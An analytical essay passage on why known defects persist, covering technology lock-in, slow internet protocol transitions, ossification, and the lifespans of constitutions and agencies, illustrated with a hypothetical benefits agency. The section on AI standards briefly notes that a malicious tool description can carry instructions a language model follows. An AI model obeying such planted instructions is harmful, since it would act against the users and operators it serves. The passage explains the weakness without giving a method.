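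Most of this evidence suggests that engagement ranking lasts because people profit from it, not because it is too complex to remove. A platform's owner can change the ranking for everyone overnight, without asking users or advertisers to replace anything. The benefits agency, by contrast, would also have to deal with the banks, courts and towns that had come to depend on its rule, so we can learn little from the history of social media feeds about how hard that kind of dependence would be to undo.

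## Why known defects persist in internet protocols and technical standards

Internet protocols are a better test of that kind of dependence than social media feeds. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data, and each major one connects machines belonging to thousands of companies, governments and households, so no single owner can replace it quickly. Engineers have known about defects in several of them for decades. The history of these protocols helps show whether an inferior arrangement can last after people know of a better one.

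### How a small lead can decide a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how an inferior option could win in the first place. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines people who choose one at a time, in random order, between technologies A and B. The better-known version of the model is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Half of the people naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but there are *increasing returns*, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. To somebody who prefers B, the two technologies are worth

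$$U_A = a + s\,n_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_B = b + s\,n_B$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are what she would get from each technology if nobody else used it, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already adopted each, and $s$ is the gain from each of those adopters. She chooses A against her own preference if $U_A$ is larger than $U_B$, which happens when

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}$$

With $b - a = 2$ and $s = 0.1$, the threshold is 20. Once A leads by 21 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, so everyone does. Each choice widens the lead, and B never recovers. Until then, the lead rises and falls like heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, so the better technology can lose. If both groups' preferences are equally strong, each technology has an even chance of winning, and it takes 441 adopters (21 × 21) on average to settle which one does.

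The model also explains why small incentives work only early. When A leads by 25, it is worth 0.5 more than B to somebody who naturally prefers B, so a subsidy of 1 would be enough to make her choose B. After a thousand more people adopt A, the subsidy would have to be more than 100.

In Arthur's model, nobody can wait or try to predict what others will choose, and each new adopter always adds value to the technology they choose. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if these gains level off. People also choose only once and keep what they chose, so the model shows how an inferior option can win, but not whether people would keep it once they all knew of a better one.

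### The dispute over QWERTY

The typewriter keyboard, as David describes it, is the standard example of people keeping an inferior option. Around 1870, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to make its typebars jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 machines with his layout, QWERTY, in the United States, and rivals were building typewriters that had no typebars to jam. The home row of one rival keyboard had ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But touch typing developed on QWERTY keyboards. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change a machine's keys cheaply, but trained typists couldn't easily change their habits, so by about 1905 the main rival manufacturers offered QWERTY too.

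David called QWERTY the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on a keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1932 and repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this claim in a 1990 article. They reported that Dvorak had probably been involved in the Navy's experiments, and that a 1956 government study had found retraining not worth the cost. The ten-day figure also makes it hard to explain why employers didn't retrain their typists. David points out that companies have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere, but by his figures, a typist who stayed for just one month would have repaid the cost of her training about twice over.

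Later research supports part of each side's case. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong evidence that specific historical circumstances shaped the keyboard. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) found that QWERTY and its national variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Both findings can be true, because an accident may select one of several layouts that work well.

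Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which differ in whether anyone made a mistake that they could have avoided:

| Degree | What happened | Example with video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects but did no harm | The VHS and Beta formats were equally good, and VHS won by luck |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known | Beta proved better only after most people had bought VHS |
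| Third | People knew of a better option, or could have, and had a feasible way to get it | Buyers preferred Beta but chose VHS because each was unaware that the others agreed |

They argue that evidence for the first two degrees is common and that writers often present it as if it proved the third. Only known, avoidable errors support the fear that people would keep a flawed arrangement they could have fixed.

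The real history of video recorders gives little support to that fear, or to the idea that an early lead decides a market. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, Sony's Beta machines had the American market almost to themselves for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. The larger VHS cassette could hold a whole film or football game.

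In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how often participants in laboratory markets would stick with an inferior product. They found no lasting cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

But Liebowitz and Margolis define avoidable errors in a way that makes them hard to find. They count the trouble of organizing a switch as a real cost, so keeping the old arrangement is not an error if that cost exceeds the gain. By this reasoning, the benefits agency would be right to keep its recovery standard in the tenth year if repeal cost more than it was worth, even though claimants would go on receiving false demands. Their definition still includes errors that people could have avoided earlier, so the agency's standard would count as an error if somebody knew about the fault in the first spring, when a memorandum could have fixed it.

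Margolis and Liebowitz's argument also relies heavily on ownership. In an example they take from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B is worth more once it has over thirty adopters. A company that owned B could pay the first few people more than 6 each to choose it and recover the money from later customers. Nobody owns laws or the basic internet protocols in this way. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior options lack empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known."

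### The long move to IPv6

Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs an address. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion, which is too few. Engineers published a successor with far more addresses, IPv6, in 1995, and a transition plan less than a year later. The planners expected computers to run both versions until everyone had IPv6 and operators could quietly retire IPv4, according to *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a review for the Internet Architecture Board also known as RFC 8170.

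Three decades later, the move to IPv6 is about half complete. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 first passed 50 percent on March 28. The Internet Society's average across several sources was 43 percent. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives 42 percent, because APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, weights each country by its number of internet users. Google's and APNIC's figures measure users, not traffic. Adoption also varies widely by country, from 73 percent in France to 10 percent in Spain. A reader commented under APNIC's article that both Google's and APNIC's figures have risen by about 10 percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace, Google's would reach 90 percent in about 2038.

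The main obstacle to adopting IPv6 is that a device with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A company that adopted IPv6 early still had to keep IPv4 to reach everyone else, so it paid for two systems and gained little. Engineers also found ways around the shortage of IPv4 addresses, most importantly network address translation, which lets many devices share one address. Thaler reports that the Internet Architecture Board wanted such methods to be short-term fixes with an exit plan. The Board also warned that general use would make people depend on them more. These methods worked well enough to weaken the case for IPv6 further.

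Governments tried to speed up IPv6 adoption. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but few of these measures had much effect. Adoption did not grow significantly until a few years after regional registries had run out of IPv4 addresses. Companies that were still growing moved first, because they needed addresses and had less old equipment. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio, a newer mobile network in India.

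It is debatable whether this was an avoidable error. APNIC rejects the idea that the slow pace shows a systemic failure, since companies that had invested in IPv4 wanted a return on their investment. Waiting was probably sensible for many of them. But everyone now has to maintain IPv4, IPv6 and the layers that translate between them, and Thaler warns that attackers can choose whichever protocol is weaker. Engineers foresaw the address shortage in the early 1990s, when the internet was a small fraction of its present size and switching would have been much cheaper. People might have avoided the error then, but they would have needed a finished replacement and somebody able to make everyone use it.

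### Routes and emails that anyone could fake

Security defects resemble the agency's flaw more than a shortage of addresses does, because the people who could fix them are often not the people they harm. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Engineers designed it in 1989 without a way to check these announcements. In 2008, Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to it. The false route spread to other networks and made YouTube unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

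The main repair is a system of signed records, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the holder of a block of addresses states which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that don't match. Engineers published the basic standards in 2012. By 2024 the records covered more than half of the IPv4 routes in use, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But a record protects the address holder only if other networks check it, and they do this work mainly for somebody else's benefit. The records also don't show whether the rest of a route is genuine.

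Email had a similar gap, because the protocol standardized in 1982 let senders give any address as their own. Engineers later added several checks, including the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. Adoption was slow until large email providers applied pressure. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate mail sent to their users. Companies that ignored the rule risked having their mail rejected, so the consequences now fell on the senders, who could fix the problem.

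Both repairs have taken decades, but they are well under way, and engineers added them without replacing the old protocols. This is closer to what Liebowitz and Margolis would predict than to a lock-in of centuries, except that the delay seems far longer than any technical difficulty required.

### Ossification

Some protocols have become harder to change even though their designers planned for change, a problem engineers call *ossification*. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), explain that it often affects the parts of a protocol that nobody uses. Designers leave room for new versions or features, but for years none appear. Programmers then write software that handles only the values it normally encounters, and nobody notices the mistake until somebody tries to use a new value.

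The designers of Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web connections, had to work around a known defect in existing servers and network devices. When a browser connected to a server, it sent the number of the newest TLS version it supported, and the server was supposed to answer with the newest version both supported. But many servers and devices on the network broke the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. The problem was so severe that the designers of TLS 1.3 abandoned this method, left the old version field set to 1.2, and put the real version number in an extension. They also made the start of a new connection look much like an old browser resuming an earlier session, so that devices along the way would let it through.

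TLS 1.3, published in 2018, improved security, so ossification preserved the protocol's outward form more than its function. In other cases people lost function too. The designers of IPv4 reserved one-sixteenth of its addresses, about 268 million, for future use, but nobody has managed to use them despite the address shortage. A few failures can also stop a change. According to Thomson and Pauly, failures on very few network paths were enough to prevent the use of TCP Fast Open, a method for starting connections faster.

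They attribute most of these problems to mistakes, missing context and neglect, not to deliberate opposition. This is evidence that complexity can keep a defect in place even when nobody profits from it. The benefits agency could have the same trouble. Suppose its case format had always included a field for underpayments, but every office left it blank. After ten years, some of the contractors' tools and the banks' systems might reject any file with a number in that field.

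Thomson and Pauly recommend regularly using the parts of a protocol that allow it to change. Email servers constantly receive new header fields, so they have to ignore the ones they don't recognize, and new fields rarely cause trouble. For parts that are seldom needed, software can occasionally send meaningless values, a practice known as grease. Programs that can't handle new values then fail early, while they are still easy to correct. The method has revealed problems in TLS, but Thomson and Pauly say it only imitates real use and hasn't proved effective in general.

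People can also restore a part of a protocol that has stopped working. Many servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into addresses, couldn't handle an important extension, so other software worked around them by turning it off. In 2019, the main companies and software makers removed the workaround on an agreed date. The change took an enormous effort to coordinate and left a small number of servers unreachable to most users.

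### Transitions that worked

Some protocol changes have been much faster. On January 1, 1983, the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, switched to the TCP/IP protocols, though some computers took several months longer. The network had only a few hundred computers, and the US Defense Department, which ran it, could disconnect anyone who refused. Thaler calls such a switch on a fixed date a "flag day" and considers it impractical, or even impossible, when very many parties are involved. The DNS example shows that a flag day can still work when a few large organizations act together.

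SHA-1 took longer to retire. It is a formula that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and websites' security certificates relied on it. Researchers described a serious weakness in 2005. In 2017, others published two different files with the same fingerprint, and the main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates that year, twelve years after the weakness was described. But certificates expire, so every website had to get a new one every few years anyway, and the companies that issued them could simply use a stronger formula.

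HTTPS, the encrypted form of web browsing, spread because a website that adopted it protected its own visitors at once, whether or not other sites did the same. A nonprofit, Let's Encrypt, began offering free certificates in 2015, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser started labeling all unencrypted pages "not secure." The encrypted share of pages loaded in Chrome rose from roughly half to more than nine-tenths.

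Thaler's explanation for these differences is that a transition is easiest when the people who pay for it also benefit, and when one party gains even if nobody else changes. Suppose that switching costs a company 10. It brings a benefit of 2 if the company switches alone and up to 16 more as others follow. The company should wait until the share of others who have switched reaches

$$x = \frac{10-2}{16} = 0.5$$

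Every company in the same position would wait for half of the others to move first, so none would move, although each would gain 8 if they all did. With a subsidy of 2, each would still wait for 37.5 percent of the others. If the immediate benefit were 11 instead of 2, as it may have been for many websites that adopted HTTPS, no company would need to wait.

| Change | Does a party gain by changing alone? | Who could press the rest? |
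|---|---|---|
| ARPANET to TCP/IP | No | The Defense Department |
| SHA-1 to stronger formulas | Somewhat | A few browser makers |
| Unencrypted pages to HTTPS | Yes | A few browser makers |
| Unchecked to checked routes | Very little | Large networks, to some extent |
| IPv4 to IPv6 | Mainly if it is growing | Nobody with worldwide reach |

Organizers can reduce the risk of going first even when nobody can order everyone to change. In 2011, several large competitors turned on IPv6 together for one day, so none had to fear losing customers to the others if something went wrong. They had planned to turn it off afterward, but some found no problems and left it on. Meta's settlement with the states addresses the same fear by making some payments and limits depend on similar steps by its rivals.

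Changing a default can help too. Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets networks signal that they are overloaded, failed in the early 2000s because it made some home routers crash. Later, Linux and Windows servers began to use it by default, but only when another computer asked for it, which carried almost no risk. Support among the most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 percent in late 2014.

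These cases are fairly good evidence that known defects can last for ten to thirty years without an enforcer, and that the delay depends more on who has to act than on how bad the defect is. They are weaker evidence about flawed objectives, because nearly everybody would be glad to see an address shortage or a broken version field gone, whereas contractors and towns would defend the agency's recoveries. The successes also relied on a few powerful organizations. Browser makers could force websites to become safer, but they could have delayed a repair just as effectively if they had preferred to keep the defect.

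### Standards for AI and by AI

Protocols are much easier to repair when they are new. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to outside tools and data. The first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was requesting access. A March 2025 revision added one, and a June revision made it harder for a malicious tool to obtain access meant for another tool. The June revision also removed a feature introduced in March. These repairs came within months because the protocol was new, a small group maintained it, and relatively little depended on its details.

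The revisions could not update tools already running, and they left a harder problem unsolved. A language model reads a tool's description as ordinary text, so a malicious description can contain instructions that the model follows. Changing the protocol's access rules doesn't prevent this, because the weakness is partly in the model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for AI, but AI is not known to have drafted it. Engineers probably use language models to write proposals, as officials do for other documents, but there appears to be no documented case of a model introducing a flawed objective into a published technical standard. The history of protocols therefore offers evidence about how long such an objective might last, but little evidence about whether AI would introduce one.

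AI could make existing standards harder or easier to replace. If coding assistants work best with the format most common in their training text, each new adopter makes that format more attractive. In Arthur's example, raising $s$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve the lead needed to decide the market, from 20 to 10. But AI can also rewrite old software for a new format, which lowers the cost of switching, much as typewriter makers could cheaply change their keys. Cheaper switching would help least where a company is waiting for others to move first.

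AI would also help little with information that the old format never recorded. Thaler observes that software can often translate between two protocols when they differ in form, but almost never when they differ in meaning. If the benefits agency adopted a format with a field for unclaimed supplements, AI could convert millions of old files overnight, but it could not fill in the widow's supplement because her old file had no record of it. Somebody would still have to find out what the agency owed her.

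## How long institutions last and what ends them

The internet's main protocols are less than fifty years old, so they can't show whether an arrangement survives for centuries. Political institutions have a longer record, and researchers have counted how many constitutions and government agencies survived and studied what ended the others. These counts give a rough base rate for the fifth condition, that people leave a flawed arrangement in place for a very long time.

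### National constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the written constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. They found 792, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. They counted a constitution as ended if a government suspended it, or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. They counted changes made through that procedure as amendments, however large.

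The full lifespans of the 192 constitutions still in force when the data ended are unknown. A constitution adopted in 2000 had lasted six years by then, and it might last six more or two hundred. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial, counts such a constitution among those at risk in each of its first six years and then drops it. The risk at each age is the number of constitutions that ended at that age divided by the number that reached it.

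On this method, half of all constitutions were dead by age 18, and 19 percent reached 50. In the three authors' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the halfway point is nineteen years. Cambridge University Press's page for the book prints "nine," apparently by mistake, since the book's *Conclusion* also gives a life expectancy of nineteen. If the yearly risk $h$ were constant, then

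$$(1-h)^{19} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 percent a year, and the chance of reaching 100 would be $0.5^{100/19}$, or about 2.6 percent. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count only 14 centenarians among more than 900 constitutions, which is 1.5 percent. But many of the 900 are too young to have had the chance.

However, the risk that a constitution will end changes with its age. Elkins reports in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* that the risk rises until about age fifteen, when 27 constitutions in 1,000 end each year, and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. These rates are too low to fit the nineteen-year figure, because a yearly risk that never exceeded 2.7 percent would leave at least 59 percent of constitutions in force at nineteen. The pattern of rising and falling risk is more useful than the rates themselves.

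A falling risk could mean that constitutions become safer as people get used to them, or that the fragile ones fail first. Suppose that half of all constitutions face a yearly risk of 6 percent and half face 1 percent. The average risk starts at 3.5 percent but drops to about 1.3 percent among those that survive fifty years, although no single constitution has become safer. At a constant yearly risk of 3.6 percent, the chance of lasting four hundred years is about one in two million. In the mixed group it is nearly 1 percent, and almost all of the survivors come from the lower-risk half. The average lifespan is therefore a poor guide to how long the most durable arrangements could last.

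Elkins and his coauthors also estimated what changes the risk that a constitution will end. A coup roughly doubled the risk in that year and the next two, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Each new constitution in a neighboring country within the previous five years added about 12 percent. Even so, more than half of constitutions survived major shocks. Giving courts the power to review laws cut the risk by more than 40 percent.

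The lifespans of constitutions also differ by region, from an average of 32 years in Western Europe to about 10 in Africa. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), Brian Christopher Jones found that none of the 25 countries he studied in Western Europe and North America had written a new constitution this century. A flawed rule in one of those countries would face fewer upheavals than the worldwide average suggests.

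### Why easy amendment prolongs life

The strongest influence on survival was how easily people could amend the constitution. Elkins and colleagues estimated that an easily amended constitution has a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for a rigid one. When circumstances change, a leader who can't amend the constitution has more reason to discard it. But Ginsburg and Melton later found in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) that a country's habit of amending predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does, so another country could copy a flexible rule and see no benefit.

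Norway is Ginsburg and Melton's main case. Its constitution dates from 1814, and an amendment needs only a proposal in one parliament and a two-thirds vote in a later one, after an election. They cite 316 amendments, some of which extended the vote from property owners and civil servants to all adults. Some of the largest changes did not begin as amendments. According to Langford and Berge's *Norway's Constitution in a Comparative Perspective* (2019), parliament impeached the king's cabinet in 1884 in a dispute over his veto, and the opposition leader then formed a government with majority support in parliament.

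Flexibility let Norwegians fix many flaws in their constitution, but some fixes took a long time. The original constitution barred Jews and Jesuits from the kingdom. Parliament lifted the ban on Jews in 1851 and the ban on Jesuits only in 1956, after 142 years. A bad clause can evidently last a long time even in a constitution that is easy to amend, particularly if it affects few people.

Amendment may even protect a flawed core by removing the occasion to rethink everything. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. After a year of amendments, the new text correlated with the old at 0.98, while a replacement correlated with its predecessor at only 0.53. Parliament could amend the benefits agency's rules every year to fix what claimants complained about most, and never reopen the audit standard. If the scheme had been harder to amend, it might have failed sooner, ending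 the audit standard too.

Norway's constitution also forbids amendments that contradict its "spirit" and "principles," which looks like an attempt to protect its core. But *Old and Protected?* (2017) doubts that the clause was meant to stop Norwegians from adopting an entirely new constitution.

### Government agencies

An audit standard is more like an agency than a constitution, and the two best-known counts of how many agencies survive appear to contradict each other. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined 175 American federal organizations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the count as 251 of 426, or 59 percent.

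Kaufman and Lewis disagree mostly because they studied different sets of agencies. Kaufman compared two dates fifty years apart, so he missed any agency created and abolished in between, such as the Civilian Conservation Corps, a jobs program that ran from 1933 to 1942. The organizations he started with had also already survived their riskiest years. Lewis followed new agencies from the start, including many that governments set up for short-lived purposes.

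The difference is enormous once it becomes a yearly risk. Kaufman's figures imply about 0.3 percent. Lewis's agencies began at various times, so a typical one had only about 25 years in which to fail. If they began at a steady pace and the risk was constant, a loss of 59 percent implies about 4.2 percent a year. Extending each record at a constant risk gives very different prospects:

| Record | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 40 years | Chance of lasting 400 years |
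|---|---|---|---|
| All national constitutions | 3.6% | 23% | 1 in 2 million |
| Easily amended constitutions | 0.7% | 75% | 6% |
| US agencies created since 1946 (Lewis) | 4.2% | 19% | 1 in 20 million |
| US agencies already alive in 1923 (Kaufman) | 0.3% | 87% | 26% |

The last column shows that the base rate over centuries depends almost entirely on which institutions are treated as comparable. It is not a forecast, because Kaufman's study covered fifty years, not four hundred. A new benefits scheme is more comparable to Lewis's agencies, but if it survived its first few decades, Kaufman's would be the better comparison.

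Lewis found that agencies are more likely to end when their opponents gain power. A recovery scheme that every party likes because it brings in money would therefore be less likely to end after an election than one that divides them. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, add that ending an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. So a minister who isn't sure whether a scandal reflects a bad agency or bad luck has reason to wait and see whether there is another scandal.

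An agency's objective can also outlive the agency. Kaufman noted that other units often took over the work of organizations that disappeared. If parliament abolished the benefits agency and moved its software and auditors to the tax office, Lewis's method might record a death even though the recovery standard remained in use.

### Why politics corrects slowly

In his article on increasing returns, Paul Pierson gives reasons to expect political arrangements to persist more than products do. A company that makes a bad product loses customers to competitors, while an agency usually has none. Voters find it hard to tell which rule caused a bad result. Politicians care most about the next election, so they discount a fix that costs money now and brings benefits in fifteen years. And people often design political institutions to be hard to change, because they want to bind their successors.

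At the benefits agency, the minister would pay for repeal immediately, and a later minister would get the credit. Suppose repeal costs $50 million this year and saves claimants $10 million every year afterward. Over twenty years it would save them $200 million, so it is clearly worth doing. But a minister who expects to leave in four years would see only $40 million of those savings, which is less than the cost of repeal.

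Half of all constitutions fail within two decades, which limits how far this argument can go. That failure rate is surprising if increasing returns are as strong as Pierson's account allows. It seems plausible that shocks are large enough to break even strongly reinforced arrangements, or that reinforcement protects ordinary rules and organizations better than it protects constitutions.

### Change without repeal

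Counts of births and deaths also miss institutions that keep their names and change their effects. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several such processes in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen developed the idea in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). Three of them apply directly to a flawed objective:

| Process | What happens | Example at the benefits agency |
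|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new rules and leave the old ones in place | Parliament adds a score for correct payment but keeps the score for recoveries |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect | Offices earn a fixed bonus for recoveries, and 3 percent inflation halves its value in 23 years |
| Conversion | People turn old rules to a new purpose | A new director uses the recovery software to find people whom the agency underpaid |

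Drift and conversion could end the recovery objective without a vote. They could also create one like it, since a sound rule can go wrong as the world changes. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 from 2009 into the 2020s, so it bought less each year as prices rose.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that how an institution changes depends on how easily defenders can block change and how much room a rule leaves for interpretation. Conversion, in which officials reinterpret an existing rule, requires weak defenders and a rule that is open to interpretation. Layering, in which reformers add new rules on top of old ones, is more likely when defenders are strong and the rule is precise. Rules written into software are usually precise, and the towns and contractors are strong defenders, so on this theory reformers would mostly add measures on top of the recovery standard. These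 measures would weaken the objective without removing it, and each would make the system more complicated.

### Effects that outlast an institution

Abolishing an institution may not end its effects. The standard example comes from Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). Under the *mita*, a system of forced labor that lasted from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government made more than 200 communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the old *mita* boundary with those just outside it. Around 2000, households inside consumed about 25 percent less, and their children were more likely to have stunted growth. She attributes this partly to large estates, which were more common outside the boundary and whose owners could get roads built.

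The economist Morgan Kelly challenged research of this kind in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighboring places resemble each other, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If 1,000 districts fall into 50 clusters, and the 20 districts in each cluster are practically identical, a researcher effectively has 50 observations. Treating all 1,000 as independent makes the estimated uncertainty about 4.5 times too small. Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that was similar in nearby places. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable did.

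Hans-Joachim Voth defended the field in *Persistence: Myth and Mystery* (2021). He argued that the better studies compare places within the same region and trace how an effect passed from one generation to the next, rather than just matching two maps. Broad regional patterns are less likely to distort Dell's comparison across a boundary than a comparison of whole countries, though neighboring districts can still share unmeasured traits. Kelly's criticism is a good reason to distrust the very high levels of confidence in this literature, but it is weaker evidence that history has no lasting effect.

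The mita is at best indirect evidence for the fifth condition. Peru no longer sends men to Potosí, but the mita did lasting harm through its effects on land and roads. A government could build roads without knowing anything about the mita. False debts might similarly leave families poorer long after the agency had dropped its recovery standard.

### What ended the oldest institutions

Of the 14 constitutions that lasted 100 years, four had ended for good by 2014. Liberia's ended after soldiers overthrew the government in 1980. Colombia replaced its constitution in 1991, during a wave of political and drug-related violence. Sweden (1974) and Switzerland (1999) replaced theirs in peacetime through orderly reform. Four cases are too few to support a statistical claim, but they suggest that internal reform plays a larger part in ending old institutions in stable countries than the figures for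 coups and wars imply.

Nobody has measured how AI changes any of these risks, so the last column below is inferred. It assumes that no AI-run enforcer defends the arrangement, because one might suppress all four risks.

| What ends institutions | Example | How AI might change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| War | Japan's new constitution of 1946, under American occupation | Little, because an audit standard does not prevent an invasion |
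| Coup or revolt | Liberia, 1980 | Little while soldiers and police are human, but new rulers might keep software that pays people on time |
| Crisis | Colombia, 1991 | Possibly lower, if AI keeps services running well enough that nobody has to rethink them |
| Reform from within | Sweden, 1974 | Lower if reformers ask AI to update the old rules, higher if AI makes it cheap to draft and test new ones |

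Reform is the most important of these for an obscure rule, and the one on which AI's effect is least certain. A new minister might ask a language model to modernize the benefits code and get back the same recovery standard, only more clearly written. If she instead asked whether the code pays people what the law says they are owed, she might discover in an afternoon the kind of error that Colorado's officials took years to correct.

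The size of AI's effect on how long institutions last matters as well as its direction. An arrangement has an even chance of lasting four hundred years if its risk of ending is about 0.17 percent a year. AI would have to cut the average constitution's risk about twentyfold to reach that level, but would only have to halve the risk for an institution as durable as the ones in Kaufman's sample.

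## When interdependence makes a fault too costly to undo

When courts, banks and towns rely on a faulty scheme, the fault may become irreversible or just expensive to repair. A richer or more determined government can still make an expensive repair later.

### How parts come to depend on each other

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Whenever Tempus answers, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, so she loses at most one subassembly per call. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time they add a piece, Tempus finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, while Hora finishes nine of every ten subassemblies she starts.

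Simon called systems like Hora's watch *nearly decomposable*. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of his paper, explains that the parts of a subsystem affect each other more strongly than they affect other subsystems, so in the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently. This makes it easier to repair one subsystem without disrupting the others. If 100 programs all exchange data with one another, they have 4,950 connections that a change could break. If they form ten groups of ten, with every program connected to the others in its group and one connection between each pair of groups, they have 495.

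The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems that lack this separation. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes his description of tight coupling as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items." *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, gives the example of Lake Peigneur in Louisiana. In 1980 an oil rig on the lake drilled into a salt mine beneath it. The lake drained into the mine within seven hours, and a canal that led to the Gulf of Mexico began to flow backward. Nobody died. The people running the rig and the mine had not understood how their operations were connected.

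Tight coupling, which Perrow used to explain accidents, also makes repairs risky. If the benefits agency switched off its software for a month to rebuild it, claimants would miss rent payments. But coupling can loosen over time, as Perrow thought it had in air traffic control because of better organization and technology.

The philosopher William Wimsatt (2014) argues in *Scaffolding, Entrenchment, and Combinatorial Modularity* that the more of a system depends on a part, directly or indirectly, the less that part tends to change. He calls the extent of this dependence *generative entrenchment*. The genetic code, which cells use to turn genes into proteins, is an extreme example. Individual genes change constantly, but a change to the code would alter thousands of proteins at once. Nearly all living things have therefore used the same code for billions of years, though a few microbes use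 slightly different ones.

Courts, banks and contractors all use the agency's definition of income, but little depends on the wording of an agency letter. A small fault in the definition could easily outlast a worse one in the letter.

### When repair stops paying

A simple calculation shows how growing dependence could make a repair not worth its cost. All the figures are invented. Repair pays as long as

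$$\frac{H}{\rho} > K + cN$$

Here $H$ is the harm the fault does each year, and $\rho$ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait. $K$ is the fixed cost of new rules and software, $N$ is the number of outside systems that depend on the scheme, and $c$ is the cost of adapting each one.

Suppose that false debts do $20 million of harm a year and the discount rate is 5 percent. Ending that harm permanently is worth $20 million/0.05, or $400 million. If repair has a fixed cost of $50 million, plus $1 million to adapt each dependent system, it costs more than it is worth once there are more than 350 dependent systems. With 50 at first, repair costs $100 million and is clearly worthwhile. If their number grows by 25 percent a year, there are 298 after eight years and 373 after nine, when repair would cost $423 million, more than the benefit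 of ending the harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Repair stops paying above | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 dependents | 9 years |
| The discount rate is 2 percent | 950 dependents | 13 years |
| The government counts only half the harm | 150 dependents | 5 years |
| Each dependent adds $25,000 of harm a year | 700 dependents | 12 years |
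| Each dependent adds $60,000 of harm a year | No limit | Never |

The last row shows that dependence alone doesn't entrench a fault. The cost of adapting the dependents must also grow faster than the value of ending the harm. Each dependent adds $c$ to the cost of a repair, and if it adds $h$ to the yearly harm, it raises the value of the repair by $h/\rho$. With these figures, any dependent that adds more than $50,000 of harm a year strengthens the case for repair. A town that budgets for recoveries might add that much, because it presses the agency to find more debts. A bank that accepts the agency's income certificates adds almost no harm but would still need another proof of income if the fault were repaired.

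Even then the fault can still be reversed. With 400 dependents, a repair would cost $450 million and be worth $400 million, but a government could decide that ending false debts justified the loss. Keeping the scheme instead might be reasonable by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

### The American tax agency's master file

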